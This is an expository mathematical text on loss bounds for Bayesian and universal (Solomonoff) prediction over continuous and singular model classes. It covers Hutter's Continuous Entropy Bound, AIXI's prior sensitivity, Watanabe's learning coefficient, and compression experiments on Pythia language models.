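When the loss counts wrong guesses, the total squared error could replace $D_n$ throughout. Hutter gives a counterexample for other losses, restated here with storm warnings. Suppose a missed storm means a loss of 1, a false alarm means a loss of 0.1, and storms never happen, but $\xi$ gives them a probability of 10%. The forecaster raises the alarm because its expected loss under $\xi$ is 0.09, compared with 0.10 for no alarm, and so loses 0.1. The squared error is only 0.02, which would give a bound of 0.04, less than the actual loss. The relative entropy is 0.105, which gives the correct bound of 0.21.

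### The Continuous Entropy Bound

Everything so far holds for any $\mu$ and $\xi$, so a bound on $D_n$ for continuous classes is all that remains to find. Hutter's 2003 paper on general loss and alphabet gives one as Theorem 8, the Continuous Entropy Bound. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) also treats continuous classes, in its chapter on sequence prediction. The theorem replaces the Fisher information of one observation with the mean over the first $n$,

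$$\bar J_n = -\frac1n\,\mathbf E\,\nabla_\theta\nabla_\theta^{\top}\ln p_\theta(x_{1:n})\Big|_{\theta=\theta_0},$$

and states that

$$D_n \le \frac d2\ln\frac{n}{2\pi}+\frac12\ln\det\bar J_n+\ln\frac1{w(\theta_0)}+o(1).$$

For independent observations from one distribution, $\bar J_n$ equals $J$, and the bound becomes the upper bound from 1990. Hutter's version also allows dependent observations. The prior density must be continuous and positive at $\theta_0$, and the models must be twice continuously differentiable there. The inverse of $\bar J_n$ must exist, stay bounded as $n$ grows, and be continuous at $\theta_0$ uniformly in $n$. Boundedness requires the data to keep providing information about every parameter. A parameter that affects only the first symbol violates this condition, because its mean information goes to zero.

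For dependent data, Hutter gave only a proof sketch, which replaces $J$ with $\bar J_n$ throughout Clarke and Barron's proof. His conditions are meant to ensure that the neighbourhood of $\theta_0$ still shrinks to a point and that the error of the second-order approximation does not depend on $n$. He wrote that the exact formula, with $2\pi e$, is "probably also valid" in the general case.

His main example was the class of stationary Markov processes of order $k$, in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the last $k$ symbols. Suppose rain follows a sunny day with probability 0.2, and sun follows a rainy day with probability 0.4. In the long run, two thirds of the days are sunny. The mean information is then $\tfrac23/0.16 = 4.17$ for the first parameter and $\tfrac13/0.24 = 1.39$ for the second. With uniform priors, the bound for 1,000 days is 5.9 nats. A forecaster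 who knows these probabilities predicts the next day's weather wrongly on about 267 days, and the loss bound limits the mixture to at most about 92 more errors.

The theorem also covers mixtures of several continuous classes. A forecaster who is unsure whether the weather on successive days is independent can give half the prior weight to models that treat the days as independent and half to Markov models. This adds at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats to the bound, whichever class contains the true distribution.

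### A coin with a bias of 0.3

Take a coin with $\theta_0 = 0.3$, a uniform prior and 1,000 tosses. The Fisher information is $1/0.21 = 4.76$, so the bound on $D_n$ is $2.53+0.78 = 3.3$ nats. The informed forecaster always guesses tails and is wrong 300 times on average. The loss bound allows the mixture

$$2\cdot 3.3+2\sqrt{3.3\cdot 300}\approx 70$$

further errors. An older bound by Merhav and Feder, $\sqrt{2nD_n}$, gives 81. Hutter notes that his own bound is tighter for large $n$ if the informed forecaster loses less than 1/2 per step on average.

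The true excess is much smaller. Under Laplace's rule, the mixture guesses heads only when more than half of the tosses so far were heads, or when exactly half were and the forecaster breaks the tie that way. With a bias of 0.3 and ties broken at random, the expected number of such guesses over an infinite sequence is 3.1. Each raises the probability of an error from 0.3 to 0.7, so the expected excess is 1.25 errors instead of 70.

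Most of the slack comes from replacing $Q_n$ with the total number of errors. Here $Q_n$ is 3.1, but the two forecasters together make about 601 errors. The intermediate bound $\sqrt{2Q_nD_n}$ is less than 5, but computing it requires knowing how often the mixture's guesses will differ from the informed ones.

The bound is less loose near 1/2, where a small error in the forecast can change the guess. For 1,000 tosses, the mixture makes the most extra errors, about 8, when the bias is about 0.48 or 0.52, where the bound is 85. If the coin is exactly fair, all guesses are equally good and there are no excess errors. Hutter proves that the slightly tighter version of his bound cannot be improved in general, because for every predictor there is some class, and a true distribution in it, for which the predictor's excess errors essentially reach the bound. The class of coins with a uniform prior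 is far from this worst case.

He also applies the bounds to games of chance, where the time a gambler needs to come out ahead is proportional to $D_n$. If each bet is one unit at even odds on a toss of the 0.3 coin, a gambler who knows the bias earns 0.4 units per toss on average. Losses now range over two units, so Merhav and Feder's bound becomes $2\sqrt{2nD_n}$. The mixture's expected total profit is positive once $0.4n$ exceeds this bound, which happens after about 110 tosses.

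### What a continuous class loses

For a countable class, the total squared error over an infinite sequence is finite, so the forecasts of $\xi$ converge to those of $\mu$ with probability 1. For a continuous class, the bound on the total grows like $\tfrac d2\ln n$.

This still makes the average error go to zero. For the 0.3 coin, the allowed excess falls from 7% of the tosses at $n=1{,}000$ to 0.3% at a million. Large errors must also become rare. When the forecast probability of heads is off by 0.1, the squared error summed over both outcomes is 0.02, so the expected number of forecasts at least this bad is at most 166 in the first 1,000 tosses and 338 in the first million.

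A logarithmic bound on total error still allows large errors to recur forever. A forecaster who is badly wrong at tosses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and right at all others, has a total error that grows only like $\ln n$. Proving that the forecasts converge therefore needs a separate argument. For the coin this is easy, because the share of heads converges to $\theta_0$ and the forecasts from Laplace's rule converge to the same limit. For independent data, Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, also announced bounds on the expected error of a single forecast that shrink like $1/n$, but left the proof to later work.

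### Computable parameters only

Hutter's alternative gives positive prior weight only to computable parameters, those whose digits a program can produce one after another. There are only countably many programs, so the class is countable. He proposes the weight $2^{-K(\theta)}$, where $K(\theta)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\theta$. The loss then never exceeds $K(\theta_0)\ln 2$ nats.

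If the shortest program for 0.3 is 10 bits long, the total loss is at most 6.9 nats for any number of tosses. With the uniform prior, $D_n$ passes this level after about 3.8 million tosses and keeps growing. But if $\theta_0$ agrees with 0.3 to ten decimal places and continues with 1,000 arbitrary digits, its shortest program is about 3,300 bits long, and the bound rises to about 2,300 nats. The two coins are practically indistinguishable without an enormous amount of data, and until then the forecasts for the second are about as good as for the first. In 2003 Hutter did not consider the restriction to computable parameters a serious practical problem. He used densities because analysts usually want results that depend smoothly on $\theta$.

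By 2007 Hutter had another argument for positive weights, based on universal hypotheses such as "all ravens are black". Each raven can be modeled as a coin toss in which heads means black. Under a uniform prior, after 1,000 ravens that were all black, the probability that the next 1,000 are all black is $1001/2001$, or about one half. The probability that every future raven is black is zero, and it stays zero however many black ravens are observed. If half of the prior weight is on $\theta = 1$ instead, the probability that every future raven is black is 99.9% after 1,000 black ravens.

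### The universal mixture and uncomputable parameters

Solomonoff's universal mixture $M$ extends the same weighting from coins to all computable distributions. It also includes lower semicomputable semimeasures, which a program can approximate from below and whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. Levin added them so that $M$ would belong to the class it mixes over. For any computable $\mu$, the loss of $M$ is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant.

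A coin with an uncomputable bias is not in this class. One might therefore expect $M$ to do worse on it than the simple uniform mixture, which includes every bias between 0 and 1. Hutter shows that it loses at most a constant. Although most of the individual biases are uncomputable, their mixture $\xi$ is computable, since a short program can calculate the probabilities from Laplace's rule. So $\xi$ is itself a member of the class, and $M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\xi)}\xi(x)$ up to a constant factor. Taking logarithms and averaging over data from any $\mu$, computable or not, gives

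$$D_n(\mu\|M) \le D_n(\mu\|\xi)+K(\xi)\ln 2 + O(1),$$

where $K(\xi)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\xi$ and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on $n$ or $\mu$. The Continuous Entropy Bound therefore also applies to $M$, with a larger constant. The argument works for every computable mixture, and Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, had already drawn this conclusion. He considers $M$ superior to the continuous mixtures, because it matches them up to a constant when the parameter is uncomputable and has bounded loss when $\mu$ is computable.

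The constant matters for ordinary amounts of data. Suppose the program for Laplace's rule has 100 bits, and ignore the $O(1)$ term. The program length adds 69 nats to the 3.3 for the coin with bias 0.3, and the loss bound then allows 440 extra errors in 1,000 tosses. Always guessing heads makes only 400 extra errors, so the bound is useless here. After a million tosses it allows about 9,700 extra errors, or 1% of the tosses. $M$ is also not computable.

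A common objection is that $K(\xi)$ depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. For any two fixed machines, program lengths differ by at most a constant. But Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that someone who chooses the machine after fixing the data can make the difference as large as they like. On a machine that needs a million bits for Laplace's rule, the constant is about 693,000 nats. He also notes that for any two universal mixtures, there are sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree.

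Hutter accepts that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary. He replies that forecasters should prefix the data with all available scientific knowledge, because the choice among reasonable machines has less influence on the continuation of a long sequence. This makes the constant less important in practice but relies on a judgement about which machines are reasonable. The inequality holds for every universal machine, so the objection concerns how much it guarantees for a given amount of data. According to Sterkenburg, $M$ is reliable because it assigns at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any member of its class assigns. He finds it unclear what the preference for simple models adds. Hutter's comparison of $M$ with $\xi$ is consistent with this view, because the proof needs only some positive weight on $\xi$, and simplicity affects only the size of the constant.

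### The limit for agents

All these bounds assume that the forecaster's actions do not influence the data. Someone who takes an umbrella still finds out whether it rained, and can therefore work out the loss from taking sunglasses instead. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions to maximize its expected future reward under a universal mixture, does influence what it observes, and it never sees the results of the actions it did not take.

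Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, with a small total error, but generally not those of the actions it doesn't take. Suppose an agent can open a left door, which always pays 0.5, or a right door, which always pays 1. Its prior assigns 90% probability to a world in which opening the right door once ends all rewards. The right door then has an expected reward of 0.1 per step, so the agent always opens the left one. It predicts the left door's rewards perfectly and never gets evidence against its belief about the right door. An agent can therefore have a low $D_n$ along its own path and still lose half of the available reward forever.

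Leike and Hutter prove that universal mixtures can have this defect. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as the policy's expected future rewards do not come too close to zero. For an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, they also construct a prior under which all actions are equally good. With two possible actions, the universal machine that defines this prior reads the first $m$ bits of each program as instructions for swapping the actions at each step. All combinations of swaps have the same weight, so on average the agent's actions make no difference to its rewards. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program has more than $m$ bits.

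For sequence prediction, changing the universal Turing machine changes the error bounds only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI, because a bad prior can keep the agent from ever making the observations that would correct the prior. Adding an exploration component to the agent can alleviate the problem.

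## Dependent data and singular models, 2014 to 2026

Hutter had only sketched the proof of his bound for dependent data. Lattimore and Hutter proved it in 2014, and their proof also covers non-stationary data, whose probabilities change over time. The bound is the one Hutter had stated, with the mean Fisher information $\bar J_n$ in place of $J$.

The proof works with the average relative entropy per observation,

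$$f_n(\theta)=\frac1n\,\mathbf E_{\theta_0}\ln\frac{p_{\theta_0}(x_{1:n})}{p_\theta(x_{1:n})}.$$

If the observations are independent and come from one distribution, $f_n$ is the same function for every $n$, so one second-order approximation near $\theta_0$ works for every sample size. With dependent data, the curvature of $f_n$ can change with $n$, and the region where the approximation is accurate might shrink faster than the bell curve that has to fit inside it. Lattimore and Hutter rule this out by assuming that the second derivatives of $f_n$ are equicontinuous at $\theta_0$. This means that for any tolerance, there is a single neighbourhood of $\theta_0$ in which the second derivatives stay within that tolerance of their values at $\theta_0$ for all $n$. The rest of the proof follows the 1990 proof.

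In 2003 Hutter had placed a similar requirement on the inverse of the mean Fisher information. The Fisher information at $\theta$ averages the curvature over data generated by $\theta$, while the second derivative of $f_n$ averages it over data generated by $\theta_0$. For a coin with $\theta_0=0.3$, both equal 4.76 at $\theta=0.3$, but at $\theta=0.4$ the Fisher information is 4.17 and the second derivative is 3.82. The proof approximates $f_n$, so it requires the condition on $f_n$. Lattimore and Hutter think this condition may even be necessary.

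### A coin that breaks the bound

They show what can go wrong without equicontinuity. Take a coin whose probability of heads at toss $t$ is

$$\min\left\{1,\ \theta+a_t\left(\theta-\tfrac12\right)^2\right\},$$

with a uniform prior on $\theta$, true parameter $\theta_0=\tfrac12$ and numbers $a_t$ that grow quickly. The true coin is fair at every toss. At $\theta=\tfrac12$ the probability of heads changes at rate 1 with $\theta$, whatever $a_t$ is, so the Fisher information is 4 for every $n$. (The paper prints 1/4, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) All the other conditions hold, and the bound would be $\tfrac12\ln n$ plus a constant.

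Suppose $a_t=t^2$. A parameter a small distance $\delta$ above $\tfrac12$ then shifts the probability at toss $t$ by $\delta+t^2\delta^2$, and the second term soon dominates. After 1,000 tosses, the total relative entropy reaches one nat at $\delta\approx0.0002$, compared with 0.022 for an ordinary coin. The neighbourhood of parameters that contributes substantially to the mixture is therefore about 100 times narrower, which adds roughly $\ln 100=4.6$ nats to the loss. As $n$ grows, the loss increases like $\tfrac54\ln n$. If $a_t$ doubles at every toss, the loss grows linearly, by about 0.35 nats per toss, so the average loss per forecast never goes to zero. Hutter's 2003 condition also excludes this coin, because the Fisher information grows without limit just beside $\tfrac12$.

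### Markov chains and regression

Most familiar models of dependent data meet the conditions. A Markov chain with $N$ states has $N(N-1)$ free transition probabilities, $N-1$ for each state. With the prior proportional to $\sqrt{\det\bar J_n}$, Lattimore and Hutter's bound on the redundancy is $\tfrac12N(N-1)\ln n$ plus a constant. No code can guarantee a lower rate over all such chains. For text made of 26 letters and a space, a chain in which each character depends on the one before has 702 parameters. The leading term for a million characters is $351\ln n$, about 4,850 nats (7,000 bits) in total, or 0.005 nats per character.

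Their other main application is linear regression, where the forecaster predicts a number $y_t$ from given features and knows the noise variance. The features can arrive in any order and need no probability model. The second derivatives of $f_n$ do not depend on $\theta$ here, so equicontinuity is automatic.

But the Fisher information may not be invertible. If two sensors always show the same reading, the data depend only on the sum of their coefficients, so the individual coefficients can't be determined. Lattimore and Hutter have another theorem for such cases, which replaces $\det\bar J_n$ with $\det(\bar J_n+\varepsilon I)$ for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. The result still includes $\tfrac12\ln n$ for each parameter. This gives $\ln n$ for the two sensors, although the loss actually grows like $\tfrac12\ln n$ because only the sum can be learned from the data.

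### When the curvature vanishes

A model can also be flat at the truth in every direction. Take a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $\theta^2$, and let the true mean be 0. The relative entropy per observation is $\theta^4/2$, whose second derivative at zero is zero. Parameters as far away as $n^{-1/4}$ still predict well, so the loss grows like $\tfrac14\ln n$. In general, if the first non-vanishing derivatives of $f_n$ have order $k$ and do not grow with $n$, Lattimore and Hutter's bound is

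$$D_n\le\frac dk\ln n+O(1).$$

The loss can grow even more slowly if all the derivatives vanish. In one example, a source emits independent symbols, each of which is 0 with probability $\exp(-e^{-1/\theta})$. The true parameter is $\theta=0$, so every symbol is 0. The relative entropy per symbol is $e^{-1/\theta}$, so after $n$ symbols all parameters up to about $1/\ln n$ still predict almost as well as the true one. The loss grows like $\ln\ln n$, which is about 2.6 for a million symbols.

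What matters in each case is how much prior mass lies close enough to the truth. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior mass of all parameters whose relative entropy from the truth is at most $\varepsilon$ per observation. Restricting the mixture to parameters within $1/n$ and applying Jensen's inequality gives

$$D_n\le\ln\frac1{V(1/n)}+1.$$

The bound holds without smoothness assumptions. In a regular model, $V(1/n)$ shrinks like $n^{-d/2}$, so the bound gives the usual $\tfrac d2\ln n$. The loss stays bounded in a countable class because $V$ never falls below $w_\mu$.

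### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, determines how $V$ shrinks for a very wide range of models. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a short account of it. If the relative entropy is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, and the prior is smooth and positive, then

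$$V(\varepsilon)\sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}\qquad\text{as }\varepsilon\to0.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number at most $d/2$. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number between 1 and $d$. Algebraic geometers call $\lambda$ the real log canonical threshold and can compute it by resolving singularities, which means changing coordinates so that the function becomes a product of powers. The theory doesn't cover the $\ln\ln n$ example, because the Taylor series of $e^{-1/\theta}$ at $\theta=0$ is zero but the function is not zero nearby.

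Putting $\varepsilon=1/n$ into the bound gives $\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n$ plus a constant. Watanabe proved that this is also the true size of the loss. For independent data from a distribution in the class,

$$\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}=\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+O_p(1),$$

where $O_p(1)$ is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability. Besides analyticity, the theorem needs a condition on the log-likelihood ratio between the truth and $\theta$, whose mean square must be at most a constant times its mean. Regular models have $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$. The expected loss on the next forecast is about $\lambda/n$, where a regular model has $d/(2n)$.

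Take a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $ab$, where $a$ and $b$ have independent uniform priors between $-1$ and 1, and let the true mean be 0. The relative entropy is $a^2b^2/2$. It is zero whenever $a=0$ or $b=0$, so the optimal parameters form two lines that cross at the origin. With $s=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, the prior mass within $\varepsilon$ is the probability that $|ab|\le s$, which is

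$$V(\varepsilon)=s\left(1+\ln\frac1s\right).$$

This shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/2}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$. Counting parameters would give a leading term of $\ln n$, twice the correct one. For 10,000 observations, $\ln n$ is 9.2 nats, while $\tfrac12\ln n-\ln\ln n$ is 2.4. Computing the expected loss directly gives 2.3.

Only the product $t=ab$ affects the data, which explains the factor of one half. The extra $-\ln\ln n$ comes from the prior on this product, whose density $\tfrac12\ln(1/|t|)$ is infinite at $t=0$. If the true mean is 0.5 instead, the optimal parameters form a smooth curve with no crossing, $m$ is 1, and the loss after 10,000 observations is 4.2 nats. The model's learning rate can therefore depend on the true distribution, whereas a regular model always has $d/2$.

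Lattimore and Hutter's bound also gives $\tfrac12\ln n$ for the true mean of 0, because $d=2$ and $k=4$, but it lacks the $-\ln\ln n$ term. For a mean of $ab^2$ it gives $\tfrac13\ln n$, although the learning coefficient is only $\tfrac14$. These gaps arise because the bound uses derivatives at a single point, which do not capture how the set of good parameters extends away from that point.

### A two-part code

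A mixture code never names a particular model. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, showed that a code which first transmits a model and then the data can achieve the same rate. For independent data from any distribution in the class, its extra length over the true distribution's code is

$$\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+O_p(1).$$

The theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes whose probabilities all stay above some positive number, as well as Watanabe's conditions.

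Urdshals and colleagues choose a finite list of distributions such that every model is within relative entropy of order $1/n$ of one on the list. An even grid on the parameters would use extra code length on distinctions that make no difference to the data. Each distribution on the list gets a codeword whose length is the negative logarithm of the share of parameter space lying within that distance of it, so a distribution that many parameters can produce has a short codeword. A finer list would need longer codewords without noticeably shortening the encoded data. The proof treats these shares as probabilities although the regions can overlap, and deals with the overlap only by a brief appeal to careful packing.

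The trade-off between fit and complexity can also occur within a single singular model. Around an optimum with average loss $L$ and learning coefficient $\lambda$, the total code length for $n$ symbols is about $nL+\lambda\ln n$. Suppose one optimum has a loss 0.01 nats per symbol higher than another's, but a learning coefficient 50 lower. The simpler optimum gives the shorter code up to about 54,500 symbols, after which the more accurate one does.

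### Experiments on language models

Urdshals and colleagues then tested whether the learning coefficient predicts how far real neural networks can be compressed. They used the Pythia language models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They rounded every weight to a grid of evenly spaced values and looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats per token. At that limit, the model gives the correct token about 61% of its former probability, as a geometric average.

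For each checkpoint they also estimated the local learning coefficient, the volume exponent near the trained weights. They sampled weights around the trained solution by taking gradient steps with added noise, and measured how much the loss rose on average. One estimate for the largest model took 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU.

Checkpoints with higher estimates needed finer grids. Over a large part of training, the number of grid intervals rose linearly with the estimate, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 in the fitted ranges, though the fits exclude some checkpoints. The relation was less regular for other kinds of compression. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, models with higher estimates mostly tolerated less compression, but the relation flattened for the largest model late in training. The results of removing attention heads were too erratic for the researchers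 to attempt a comparison.

The correlation is weaker evidence than the $R^2$ suggests, because both quantities increase during training and the grid size looks much the same when plotted against the training step. The link from the theory to rounding is also informal. The theory predicts that the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, is about $(\lambda/d)\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted rise in loss. The experiments found a linear relationship for the number of intervals itself, not its logarithm. With estimates of $\lambda$ in the hundreds and up to billions of weights, the formula would also allow far less than one bit per weight, which the experiments did not find.

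Urdshals and colleagues consider these estimates unrealistically low for networks of this size. The estimates depend on a temperature setting, and at the only value the theory justifies, they were too unstable to use. Urdshals and colleagues therefore rely on comparisons between checkpoints of the same model with the same settings. They also call the assumption of independent data a "severe theoretical weakness" for language, though treating each full context window as one observation makes the assumption more reasonable for pretraining.

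### Theorem 2.17 and the universal mixture

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, carried the singular rate over to Solomonoff's universal mixture $M$. The data are blocks of $b$ bits, and the parameters lie in a compact set inside a box with rational corners. The prior has a density, and the model must satisfy four conditions:

- The probability of each block changes with the parameters at no more than a fixed, computable rate.
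- All these probabilities stay above a computable positive number throughout the box.
- A program can compute the prior mass of every cell when the box is repeatedly cut in half along each axis.
- A program can compute the block probabilities at rational parameters to any accuracy.

Their Theorem 2.17 states that for every string $z$ of $n$ blocks,

$$M(z)\ge 2^{-\ell}e^{-\pi^2/6}\,\xi(z),$$

where $\xi$ is the Bayes mixture for the model and $\ell$ is the length in bits of the code for a certain machine. The code length under $M$ therefore exceeds that under $\xi$ by at most $\ell\ln2+\pi^2/6$ nats, a constant that depends on neither $n$ nor the data. If the blocks are also independent draws from a true distribution that satisfies Watanabe's hypotheses, then

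$$-\ln M(x_{1:n})\le nL_n(\theta_0)+\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+O_p(1).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is a parameter with the lowest expected loss and $L_n(\theta_0)$ is its average loss on the data. The result assumes an analytic log-likelihood ratio, a parameter set defined by analytic inequalities, a positive prior density that is a smooth function times an analytic one, and the mean-square condition from Watanabe's theorem, now relative to $\theta_0$. The prior must also give positive mass to parameters that are arbitrarily close to optimal but not optimal. The true distribution need not belong to the class.

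The proof builds a machine that turns random bits into data with almost the same probabilities as $\xi$. The machine picks a parameter cell at random according to the prior, generates a block from the model at the cell's centre, moves to a random smaller cell inside the first, and repeats. In Troiani and Murfet's example, the probability of a 1 is $(4+w_1+w_2)/16$, with both parameters uniform between 0 and 1. The machine generates the first bit from the centre of the whole square, the second from the centre of a random quadrant, and the third from the centre of a cell with sides of 1/8. The cells shrink fast enough that the error in the log probability at step $t$ is at most $1/t^2$. These errors add up to at most $\pi^2/6\approx1.64$ nats, so the same machine works for every $n$. Only the sum $w_1+w_2$ matters in this example, so the learning coefficient is $\tfrac12$ when the sum is strictly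 between 0 and 2.

Clarke and Barron's Theorem 2.3 and its counterpart in Hutter's book bound the loss of $\xi$ for regular models. Troiani and Murfet point out that a bound on $M$ needs a further step. Hutter discusses this step for continuous classes, and Troiani and Murfet prove it with an explicit machine. Their four conditions make $\xi$ computable, and Hutter observed that $M$ dominates every computable mixture, so an inequality of the same form already follows. Troiani and Murfet add the explicit construction and the singular rate.

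The theorem gives only an upper bound. If the true distribution is computable, the loss of $M$ stays below a constant for all $n$, so the term $\lambda\ln n$ eventually overstates it. The theorem therefore does not show that $M$ itself prefers models with low learning coefficients. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) relates the coefficient to programs more directly by placing Turing machines in a continuous space of machines that make random reading errors. Two programs that compute the same function can have different geometry in this space, so a Bayesian learner can favour one over the other.

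### Gradient descent

All these theorems concern averages over a prior, but developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts one set of weights to reduce the loss. As more data arrive, the posterior concentrates on the optimal parameters with the lowest local learning coefficient. Whether gradient descent also tends toward these parameters is an open question, according to Levine.

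Levine proposes studying it first in deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together and whose training has an exact solution. When the initial weights are small, the loss falls in steps, with long plateaus near saddle points. The conjecture is that a suitable version of the learning coefficient rises at each step as the loss falls. Even the definition of this version is unsettled, because the local coefficient requires a minimum, and at a saddle point the loss still decreases in some directions.
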